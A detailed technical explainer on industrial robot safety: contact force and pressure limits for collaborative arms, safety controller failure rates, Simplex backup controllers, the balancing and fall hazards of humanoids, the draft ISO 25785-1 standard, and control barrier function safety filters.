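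If the hand is lying on the bench instead, it can't recoil, so designers treat its mass as infinite, and the combined mass becomes the arm's full 11 kg. The speed limit falls to 0.31 m/s, less than a quarter of the previous figure. This limit is sufficient only if the arm backs off within half a second, because after that the force must be below 140 N. To keep the first peak below 140 N as well, the arm could move at no more than 0.15 m/s.

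The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the arm and the hand. If the worker's hand is free but moving towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at no more than 0.86 m/s. No speed setting can protect somebody who swings a hand hard into a stationary arm.

Suppose the arm carries a 3 kg housing instead of the screwdriver, with a rough edge that would touch the back of the hand over 0.2 cm². At 190 N/cm², the quasi-static limit is 38 N and the transient limit 76 N. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so the arm may move at 0.37 m/s if the hand is free and 0.08 m/s if it is trapped. The force limit of 140 N no longer matters, because the pressure limit is stricter for any contact area below about 0.74 cm².

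Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. This can't be right for the hand if the published pressure and force limits both apply, because above 0.74 cm² the force limit sets the maximum speed, and a larger contact area doesn't raise it.

An arm limited to 8 cm/s would be very slow, so it is better to cover the edge or turn it away from the worker. Under the 2016 specification, designers were to avoid sharp contact in all cases, according to Kirschner and colleagues. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) cites work that classes a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp.

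### Checking the force with a measuring device

Kirschner and colleagues found a contradiction in the 2016 specification that can lead an engineer to choose the wrong speed. One definition of transient contact depends on whether the body part can move, while another adds that the contact must be short. If a robot arm traps a hand and backs off within half a second, the contact meets only part of each description. A guide from the inspection company TÜV Austria treats contact as transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person can then withdraw. An engineer who follows it may use the hand's mass of 0.6 kg in the calculation, even though the trapped hand can't recoil, and let the gearbox arm move at 1.36 m/s instead of 0.31 m/s.

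The researchers tested the calculation on four commercial arms. They didn't test the speeds calculated for a free hand, about 1.25 m/s, because they expected the force to exceed the 500 N their measuring device could take. For a trapped hand, the formula allowed speeds between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s and predicted a peak force of 280 N. The measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 N. The highest came from a Techman TM5 arm near the centre of its working range. Further out, the same arm at the same speed produced 292 N.

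Using a more accurate mass didn't help. For an arm made by Franka Emika, the researchers replaced ISO's approximate 5.54 kg with 2.9 kg, calculated from the arm's posture. This raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s, and the measured force reached 413 N, probably because the formula leaves out how quickly the arm detects contact and brakes. For the back and shoulders, the formula mostly predicted too much force rather than too little.

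For a trapped hand, the formula is therefore useful only for choosing a starting speed for tests. If it were as far off for the gearbox arm as for the TM5, the arm's speed would have to drop from 0.31 m/s to about 0.2 m/s.

To measure the force, an engineer fixes a device with a force sensor and a spring where the hand would be. The spring has the published stiffness of the hand. The engineer drives the arm into the device at the programmed speed and records the force over time. The peak in the first half-second has to stay below the transient limit, and the force after that below the quasi-static limit. If the contact surface is small or uneven, the engineer also needs a pressure-sensitive film. Each test has to be repeated, and Kirschner and colleagues ran theirs three times.

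The researchers needed about six trials, taking 0.87 hours, to find the fastest acceptable speed for one contact point and one part of the body, without measuring pressure. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours. Since a change to the cell calls for new measurements, moving one screw position could require most of a working day of testing, which gives the factory a strong reason to skip the test. The researchers suggest giving engineers maps of the forces each arm produces at different speeds and positions, so that they need fewer trials.

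### Where the limits come from

ISO's pressure limits come from the University of Mainz pain measurements. Researchers there pressed a small metal block against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each reported the onset of pain. ISO set the limits at the 75th percentile of the results, so at that pressure about three quarters of the subjects would already have felt pain.

The force limits have weaker support. Behrens and colleagues say these limits are estimates from earlier literature, which ISO regarded as preliminary. The doubling for transient contact also came from earlier studies, because the Mainz subjects experienced only slow pressing. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO nevertheless kept the contact method and its limits unchanged in the 2025 standard.

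Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the preliminary values. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body, using a slow press for pinching and a pendulum for impacts. They based their proposed limits on a workforce that is 70% male because men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body. For pinching the hand, most of their force limits are close to ISO's. For example, they propose 150 N for the palm and the back of the hand, compared with ISO's 140 N. For the shoulder joint, they propose 60 N, while ISO allows 210 N.

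One study's pressure limit for pinching the palm is 60 N/cm², less than a quarter of ISO's 260 N/cm². But only 11 people took that test, compared with 40 for the pinching force on the shoulder, so the shoulder result is the stronger argument for changing the standard.

They also found that the doubling for transient contact is only a rough average. People tolerated 1.1 to 2.7 times as much force in a blunt impact as in a blunt pinch, with an average of 1.8. A factor of two is therefore too generous for some parts of the body and too strict for others. Evidence on impacts is still scarce, and a more recent trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, covered only two parts of the body.

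Han and colleagues instead suggest basing limits on the most pain people can bear, to let robots work faster, because few of the men they tested had even minor bruises. They pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 40 men in their twenties and recorded the force at which pain began and the most force the men could bear. On the back of the hand, the 75th-percentile force was 87 to 96 N for the onset of pain, below ISO's 140 N, and 437 to 460 N for the most they could bear.

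This is a poor basis for a factory limit. The subjects were rested young men who knew what was coming and could end the test at any moment, whereas a robot may hit an older worker who isn't expecting it. Some existing limits are already close to what these men could bear. ISO allows 180 N at the pelvic bone, where they could bear 178 N.

The data doesn't support telling factory workers that a robot within the limits won't cause them pain, but this doesn't mean the robot will break bones. In Behrens and colleagues' first tests, on the arms and legs, the forces that caused pain were well below those that could cause injury.

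### What the approximations cost

Integrators often complain that these limits make robots too slow. In a survey of German integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much of the lost speed comes from simplifying the contact model, using a Franka Emika Panda arm with no tool. Their baseline is the average speed permitted when the controller uses the arm's actual effective mass in each posture and the person is free to recoil. The table shows how much of that speed remains under more cautious assumptions.

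| Part of the body | ISO's approximate mass | Trapping possible | Both | Both, and contact may be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Chest | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Lower legs | 56% | 49% | 27% | 12% |
| Face | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |

For the hands, the possibility of trapping affects the speed limit far more than the error in the mass does. An integrator may therefore gain more speed by moving a bench so that the arm can't pin a hand against it than by buying a better mass model. If the controller has no information about which part of the body the arm might hit, it has to use the limit for the face, which is about 0.10 m/s with the approximate mass and possible trapping.

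ISO's approximate mass is usually cautious, but in some postures the arm's effective mass is higher, so the calculated safe speed is too high. Zanella and colleagues also find that ISO's quasi-static calculation may underestimate the danger to a trapped body part, because it still treats that part as a mass that can recoil. Their percentages compare one calculation with another, and the forces Kirschner and colleagues measured suggest that even the most detailed calculation needs a physical test.

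### Choosing distance, force or a fence

Speed and separation monitoring suits an arm that is fast, heavy or sharp, as long as people approach it only occasionally and there is spare floor space. At 1 m/s the example arm needs about 1.5 m of clear space, and more with a floor scanner. If somebody has to work within half a metre, the arm will hardly ever move. A scanner also can't stop a part that flies out of the gripper.

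Power and force limiting suits a slow, light arm with rounded surfaces that works at the same bench as a person. It is a poor choice if the tool or the workpiece is sharp, or if the arm can hit someone's face. It also requires new force measurements when the product changes.

A fence is better when the robot can throw parts or hot metal, when sharp edges can't be covered, or when the arm has to run fast and people have no reason to go near it. A fence often takes up less floor space than a scanner field, because nobody can walk through it while the arm is braking. Servicing the robot still requires a separate safety measure.

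A single cell can use a fence, the distance formula and force limits. In the gearbox cell, the caged rack needs a fence, since nobody has to be there while the arm fetches a housing. Between the rack and the bench, the arm can follow the distance formula. *Safe physical HRI* covers combining the distance and force methods. For this arm, both methods give a speed limit of 0.31 m/s at a distance of about 0.75 m. Farther away, the formula permits higher speeds. Closer in, a blunt arm that has passed its force tests can continue at its contact speed instead of slowing to a stop.

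The screwdriver tip would fail any pressure test, so it needs a spring-loaded sleeve with a broad, soft rim that touches the hand before the tip does.

Lowering the housing is the hardest step to make safe, because it can trap a hand underneath. At 0.2 m/s the arm needs 0.23 s to stop, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 37 cm in that time. Adding the 25 cm allowance, the light beam would have to be more than 60 cm from the housing, which is more than the depth of many benches. If the bench can't be that deep, the arm should wait above it until the worker's hands are out, and a barrier should then keep them out until the housing is down.

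## An independent safety controller, and robots that cannot simply be switched off

In the gearbox cell, the arm may move no faster than about 0.3 m/s wherever it could trap a worker's hand. A programmer could enforce that limit with one line in the task program, and it would probably work at first. But the factory's programmers and the robot's maker keep changing the software, and any change can accidentally remove the limit.

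Testing can't rule this out. Suppose the production software depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the gripper is holding a part. These can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a test rig checking a thousand combinations a second would take 35 years to check them all. Real production software has far more conditions, and the order in which they change also matters. A safety function with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 combinations, which an engineer can test in an afternoon.

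Integrators put the speed limit in the safety controller because its program is short and seldom changes. The safety controller has no data on why the arm is moving, so it stops harmless movements that exceed the limit as well as dangerous ones. It also enforces whatever settings the integrator enters, including a limit of 3.1 m/s typed in place of 0.31 m/s.

### Detection, evaluation and reaction

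Engineers usually divide a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to describe a standard emergency stop from Siemens, its authors' employer. A person presses a button (detection), a fail-safe controller determines from the signal that the machine must stop (evaluation), and two contactors, which are heavy electrical switches, cut the power to the motors (reaction).

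Each part has to keep working after something in it breaks. The two contactors are in series, so if one welds shut, the other can still cut the power and stop the machine. The controller then checks whether both contactors opened, and prevents a restart if one didn't. Without that check, the machine would run normally on one good contactor until that one failed too, and then pressing the button would not stop it. The button has two contacts for the same reason, and the controller compares them.

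Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect. In the Siemens example it is at least 99%. Redundancy helps less when one event, such as a power surge that welds both contactors, can disable both halves. ISO's method awards points for precautions against these common-cause failures, and a redundant design needs at least 65 points.

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop if a regular message doesn't arrive on time. Watchdogs make it possible to send stop commands over an ordinary wireless network. PROFIsafe, a protocol for this purpose, numbers each message and adds a checksum and a time limit, so the receiver can detect messages that are lost, damaged or late. With a short time limit, a brief loss of signal stops production, but each extra 100 ms adds 16 cm to the separation distance at walking speed. A watchdog can't detect a program that sends the wrong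 message on time.

EN 60204-1, the standard on machines' electrical equipment, defines three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop removes power immediately. A Category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine under control and then removes power. A Category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on. Category 1 is gentler on an arm carrying a casting, but it relies on the motion controller to brake. If the arm slows too gradually, the safety controller can still cut the power and let the mechanical brakes stop it.

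### Adding up the failure rates

ISO's standard on safety-related control systems assigns each performance level a range for the dangerous failure rate (PFHD), which is the average probability per hour that a safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. The last column of the table converts these ranges into the average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

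| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

A safety function fails if any part of its chain fails, so engineers add the rates of the parts. Ding and colleagues give these figures for the Siemens emergency stop:

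- detection, by the button: 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour
- evaluation, by the fail-safe controller with its input and output modules: 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour
- reaction, by the two contactors: 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years, which is well within PL e. Ten thousand such cells, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have one dangerous failure about every three and a half years. If the same cells barely met PL d, they would have 40 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if someone needs the stop before the fault is repaired.

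The weakest part limits the performance level (PL) of the whole chain. If the integrator replaced the button with a scanner rated at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total would be 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ and the chain would drop to PL d, however good the controller and contactors were.

These figures are less precise than they look. Ding and colleagues also list results for the same equipment under a parallel standard, IEC 62061. There, the rate for the contactors is five times higher, the rate for the button is almost eight times lower, and the total is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. Both totals support the same performance level, so the choice of method doesn't matter here, but a 30% lower rate isn't a good reason for a designer to prefer one product to another.

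The rates also cover only random hardware failures. If the integrator draws a scanner field 30 cm too small, the total stays at 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ even though the worker is unprotected every day. Other parts of the standard deal with such mistakes through reviews, tests and rules for writing the software.

### Default levels for each kind of stop

The earlier edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to meet PL d with a redundant structure. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition instead lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop.

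Designers treat the red emergency stop button as a supplement to the automatic stop, because it helps only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. It therefore does not need to be as reliable as the light curtain, which triggers the automatic stop.

A designer can use the default or follow the result of a more comprehensive risk assessment. For the worker's hand under the descending housing, the rating graph gave PL e, one level above the default for a protective stop. An integrator who used the default could install a function that fails ten times as often as is acceptable for that hazard. Defaults save work in ordinary cells, but they don't justify ignoring a higher risk shown in the cell's own hazard table.

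The 2025 edition also calls for a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, that stops the machine without releasing the load. IBF Solutions expects this to discourage workers from using the emergency stop to switch the robot off.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Cutting the power is the crudest way to take control from the production software. A more general method, the Simplex architecture, hands control to other software. Its designers wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update them while the machines were running. The architecture pairs a complex controller that does the job well, but that nobody has proved safe, with a simple backup that does the job badly or not at all, but that engineers can test exhaustively. A decision module watches the machine and chooses which of the two controls it.

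*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The complex controller can be a neural network because it needs no proof of safety. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the method to systems that contain one.

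The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup controller. Suppose the arm is 30 cm from the edge of its permitted area and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 cm to stop, and a decision module that checked only this distance would leave the production controller in charge. But the module can't act again until its next check, 0.1 s later. If a fault makes the production controller accelerate the arm at 5 m/s² during that time, the arm covers 12.5 cm and reaches 1.5 m/s before the backup takes over. It then needs another 45 cm to stop, and ends up 27.5 cm past the edge.

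The module therefore has to predict one step further ahead. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), it calculates what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the backup controller then took over. If the result is unsafe, it switches to the backup immediately. In the example, it has to switch while the arm is still nearly 58 cm from the edge. With checks every 10 ms, that distance falls to 23 cm, so a faster decision module lets the arm use much more of its space.

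This guarantee holds only if the decision module and the backup controller run correctly in every interval, so a crash that freezes the whole computer stops both. The original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves the decision module and the backup to a separate chip, which also protects them from malicious software in the main controller. A robot cell's safety controller follows the same principle.

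In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module returns control once the system is safe and stable. That suits a vehicle that has drifted off its path, but in the gearbox cell a person still has to press the restart button.

Some backup controllers are too complicated to prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that proof. Roughly, the machine always keeps a checked plan that ends safely. It switches to a new plan only if that plan also passes the check, and otherwise follows the old one. In one case study, simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method still needs an accurate model of how the machine will move,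 and enough time to run the check.

The backup for a fixed arm can be as simple as a set of brakes, but a walking robot needs a backup that can keep it balanced.

### When removing power is the hazard

A walking robot falls without power, because software has to keep adjusting its joints to keep it balanced. Machine safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap".

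A falling humanoid can hurt a person far more than the contacts that power and force limiting allows. Digit 5, the newest robot from the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to the company. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 m up, a fall releases roughly 1,100 J, about 2,000 times the energy that the gearbox arm could put into a worker's free hand. It could land on a person standing within about two metres. Humanoid makers told Mint that they were unaware of anyone seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few humanoids have worked next to people so far.

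Agility Robotics reports in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier version of its Digit robot fell if it lost communication with an external safety controller the company had added. A fixed arm stops safely when it loses the signal, but for Digit the loss created a new hazard.

Agility then gave Digit a Category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the robot keeps power to its joints until it can stop without falling over. The robot also has a safety controller that meets PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That grade covers the controller that commands the stop, but not the balancing software that has to keep the robot upright while it stops.

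### The Siemens humanoid cell

Ding and colleagues set out to find which part of the chain they couldn't certify. They built a work cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m around a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, using certified parts wherever they could. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor also closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain covered the open side.

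When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sends a stop command to the robot over wireless PROFIsafe. A program on the robot's own computer then has the balancing software stop the robot while keeping it upright. The system has no contactors to cut the robot's power. The robot stays still until an operator clears the area and acknowledges the stop. The robot also has a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles, but the engineers left the sensor out of their safety argument because they had no evidence of how reliable it was.

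The table shows how long each step takes.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 ms | 39 ms measured, 192 ms at the watchdog limit |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 ms | 1,000 ms |

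Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s. The longest times add up to 1.12 s when the measured wireless delay is used. However, they write that a certifiable limit has to use the worst value of each term. A message could take up to 192 ms before the watchdog intervened, and using that value raises the total to 1.27 s.

At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.8 m in 1.12 s and 2.0 m in 1.27 s. The cell is only 1.5 m deep, so if the light curtain stood at its edge, somebody could walk through it and reach the robot anywhere along the direct line across the cell before the robot had stopped. The separation formula adds 13 cm for a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide. If the robot were walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s and slowed evenly during the last second, it would also come 0.3 to 0.4 m closer. The curtain would therefore have to stand more than two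 metres from the nearest point where the robot was working when the stop began.

Faster electronics would help only a little. Eliminating the wireless delay would save 6 to 31 cm, whereas cutting the mechanical stopping time from 1.0 s to 0.3 s would save 1.1 m.

The engineers also tested what happens when communication fails. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s without toppling. This is a clear improvement on a robot that falls when it loses its signal, but 12 trials are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 22% per stop. Ding and colleagues leave reliability tests and measurements of stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

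### Why the balancing software has no failure rate

The engineers could calculate a failure rate for the contactors in the Siemens emergency stop because contactors wear out predictably. The maker tests how many operations they survive, estimates what share of their failures are dangerous, and derives a rate from these figures and how often the machine uses them. Electronic parts have published failure rates.

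Whether balancing software fails depends on the robot's situation when the stop command arrives, not on wear. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one with a foot in the air generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, so it takes longer to stop. Stopping harder may be less safe, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over. A fixed arm doesn't have this problem, so its designer can usually make it safer just by making it brake harder.

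To calculate a failure rate, an engineer would have to know how often each situation occurs and how often the software fails in it. The rate depends on the floor, the load and the state of the joints, and a software update can change it. The G1's maker keeps the balancing software private, so Siemens couldn't inspect it. The computer that runs the software isn't built for safety functions and has no established diagnostic coverage.

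Running two copies of the same balancing program wouldn't help much, because both would make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas two contactors rarely weld shut at the same moment. A second program with a different design might avoid the mistake, but it would still depend on the same legs, battery and floor.

A standing humanoid also has to keep its balance after it stops. It can fall an hour later because a sensor fails, a joint overheats or somebody bumps into it, while an arm with its brakes on stays in place for a week without power.

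The sum for the G1 cell therefore includes an unknown, the dangerous failure rate of the balancing software and everything it depends on. If detection and evaluation were as good as in the Siemens example, they would contribute about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. To reach PL d overall, the unknown rate would have to be less than about one in a million hours, and no practical number of test hours on one robot could demonstrate that.

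### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position and speed. They used a G1 that takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. They recorded the robot's movements, replayed them in a simulator and triggered a stop at many different moments. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled that moment unsafe. They then took more samples wherever the network made mistakes. With this method, the network reached 88% accuracy on unsafe moments with about 7,300 samples, while sampling evenly took 12,600 to reach 89%.

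Most of the unsafe moments in this task occurred while the robot was standing still to pick up or put down the object, when its arms hit something as they returned to their default position. The stopping software had no information about the surroundings. A designer could remove many of these hazards by letting the robot freeze its arms near the conveyor, which seems better than predicting the collisions.

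On recordings from the physical robot, the network correctly identified 94% of the unsafe moments but raised false alarms at 30% of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every false alarm would get little done. In simulation, more friction underfoot reduced the network's accuracy on unsafe moments from 89% to 75%, because the robot tripped in ways that weren't in the training data. New rubber soles or a freshly cleaned floor might have a similar effect in a factory, and nobody would notice until the robot fell.

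Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, the safety integrity level roughly equivalent to PL d, because a stricter setting identifies more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation. This confuses the share of unsafe moments missed with the rate of failure over time. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts one failure in 100 for SIL 2 only if the function is needed no more than once a year. For a function in frequent use, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, a monitor that missed 1% of unsafe states would fail every 100 hours on average. The stricter setting also rejects 38% of safe moments. Three of the Siemens engineers who co-wrote the paper also worked on the later G1 study, which concludes that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't provide a certifiable failure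 rate.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that isn't tied to one task. One network estimates the probability that the robot's stopping software will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. If both estimates have favored a stop at each of the last five control steps, about a tenth of a second, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise it lets itself fall, with its joints resisting the motion.

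The stopping software itself succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts, which started from a wide range of human movements. It worked well at speeds below 2 m/s and became unreliable between 2 and 3 m/s.

In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall. The monitor wrongly approved only 31 of these, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded and made those robots fall deliberately. This raised the total number of falls from 797 to 2,288. The robots may still suffer less damage overall if a damped fall does much less damage than a failed stop, but nearly three times as many falls could easily be worse for a person standing nearby. The robot needs a way of falling that is safe for people, and Long and colleagues say that designing one was outside the scope of their work.

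Their trials on a physical G1 are hard to interpret. They ran five movements 30 times each. The three easiest failed one to three times each, although the simulation had predicted almost no failures. For the fourth, the paper gives one failure in 30 in one sentence and a 50% failure rate in the next. The hardest failed 28 times. The researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the monitor's own output, which makes the trials a weak test of the monitor.

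### Making a fall less dangerous, or impossible

Most research on falling robots is about protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software that detects an unavoidable fall and moves the robot to protect its sensors and joints. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 humanoid that went limp hit the ground with peak forces above 400 N, harder than one that controlled its fall. Controlling the fall therefore seems worthwhile, but a robot that stretches out an arm to protect its head may hit somebody with the arm.

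The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that if its 80 kg humanoid can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building. Its weight still comes down, but close to where it was standing, so people need less clearance. However, a robot often falls because something has broken, and a seized knee may also prevent it from folding up.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot is meant to get into a safer position before anything goes wrong. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller can make it move around a person, stop or sit down. Sitting down is promising because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall if it loses power. But sitting takes time, so the robot has to detect people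 early enough to finish.

NVIDIA says Agility is using NVIDIA's safety computing platform in Digit's system for detecting people. This could address one of the gaps Siemens found, the lack of a suitable computer on the robot. It wouldn't by itself supply a failure rate for the balancing software. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how Digit 5 behaves around people in ordinary work.

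A wheeled base avoids most of the problem. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its two-armed robots in a wide base, which keeps the weight low. Such a robot can stay upright without power, so a designer can use contactors and the ordinary calculation. The integrator still has to check that it won't tip when its arms are stretched out with a full load, especially on a ramp. A wheeled robot is unsuitable if it must climb stairs to reach a broken machine, but on a flat factory floor, legs seem to add nothing that would justify the extra risk.

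The remaining option is to keep people out. Agility's robots at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas enclosure, according to Mint. A fence around a humanoid has to stand farther away than the robot can reach when it falls, or be strong enough to stop it. The robot can then fall without hurting anybody outside, and the factory can use a certified lock on the gate. A technician who goes in to help a fallen robot still needs a way to make sure it won't try to get up.

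### The planned standard for robots that balance

No existing standard properly covers this hazard, and MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1* makes the case for a new one. ISO 10218 leaves out the hazards of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, the stage at which national bodies send in comments. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that the committee was still reviewing it and that ISO's member countries would then have to vote on it. Mint reports that publication is expected in mid-2028. Until then, a maker can follow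 the draft but can't claim to comply with a finished standard.

This first part is for robot makers. A second part, for the people who integrate robots into workplaces, will follow, so integrators may have to wait longer for guidance on, for example, where to put light curtains.

Like ISO 10218, the draft excludes nuclear sites, underground workings and explosive atmospheres. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are fully controlled by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that a technician steers remotely through a damaged plant, although that robot would fall just as hard if its power failed.

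## Checking every movement before it is made

When the worker in the gearbox cell comes too close, the safety controller can only slow or stop the arm. Bajrami and colleagues describe a common method that lowers the arm's speed steadily as a person approaches, from full speed at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. When the person is halfway between the two edges, the arm runs at half speed, even if it is moving away from them.

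A safety filter makes finer corrections. It is software that sits between the program that proposes a movement and the motors that carry it out. Many times a second, it checks the proposed command and passes on either that command or the closest one that keeps the robot within its limits. An arm that would otherwise stop can often slow down a little or take a wider path around the worker instead. But the filter needs accurate data on where people are and how the arm will respond, and its calculations are much harder to check than a safety controller's short program.

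### Limiting how fast the gap may close

Suppose an arm and a person are on the same straight line, a distance d apart, and the arm must never come closer than 0.25 m. Engineers write this as a function h that is zero or more while the situation is safe:

h = d − 0.25

A rule that only required h to stay above zero would let the arm approach at full speed until it was too late to brake. A control barrier function also limits how fast h may fall:

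rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The gain γ sets how cautious the filter is. With a gain of 2 per second, h may fall each second by at most twice its present value, so the limit tightens as the gap closes. If the arm approaches at speed v and the person at speed w, the gap shrinks at v + w, and the condition becomes:

v ≤ γ(d − 0.25) − w

The arm may approach a person standing still at up to 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 m/s when it is 1.0 m away, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away. If it starts at 1.0 m and always moves as fast as the condition allows, it is 0.35 m away after one second and 0.26 m away after two, and it never reaches 0.25 m.

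If the person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s, the limit at 1.0 m becomes 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s. The standard speed limit formula would let the same arm keep approaching at 0.56 m/s, because it only requires the arm to be at rest before the person gets there. The barrier condition is meant to keep the gap open even if the person never stops walking. When the person is 25 cm away, the arm has to retreat at 1.6 m/s. An arm on a fixed base soon runs out of room, and it may hit somebody else while retreating.

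The condition can also require faster braking than the motors can deliver. An arm following the limit must decelerate at γ times its speed, which is 3 m/s² at 1.5 m/s, but the arm in the earlier examples brakes at only 2.5 m/s². The designer could reduce γ to 1.8, which lowers the permitted speed at 1.0 m to 1.35 m/s, or could include the braking distance in h.

### The general condition and the nearest permitted command

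A real arm has several joints and moves in three dimensions, so engineers describe the arm and the person together by a state x, which lists their positions and speeds. The state changes according to

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the command to the motors, g describes how the command affects the state, and f covers everything that happens regardless of the command, such as a person walking. The general condition is

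∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h)

The symbol ∇h measures how much h changes when each part of the state changes slightly, so the left-hand side is the rate of change of h. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, and γh is the simplest choice. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is a widely used overview of the method. By a theorem in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a robot that starts safe stays safe if every safe state has a permitted command and the controller always picks one, without abrupt jumps between commands.

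Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined these conditions with performance goals in an optimisation that a computer can solve while the machine is running. They had cars in mind. In a safety filter, the optimisation usually takes this form:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors

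If the proposed command u₀ meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. When there are several people, or several points on one body, each pair of a body point and a robot point adds another condition.

For example, suppose the person is straight ahead at 0.5 m, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. The task program commands 0.8 m/s towards the person and 0.6 m/s sideways. The nearest permitted command is 0.5 m/s towards the person and 0.6 m/s sideways, which turns the arm about 13 degrees off its path. A controller that could only scale the speed would reduce both speeds, to 0.5 and 0.375 m/s, and keep the arm on its path. Leaving the path saves time but may take the arm into a fixture or past its target hole.

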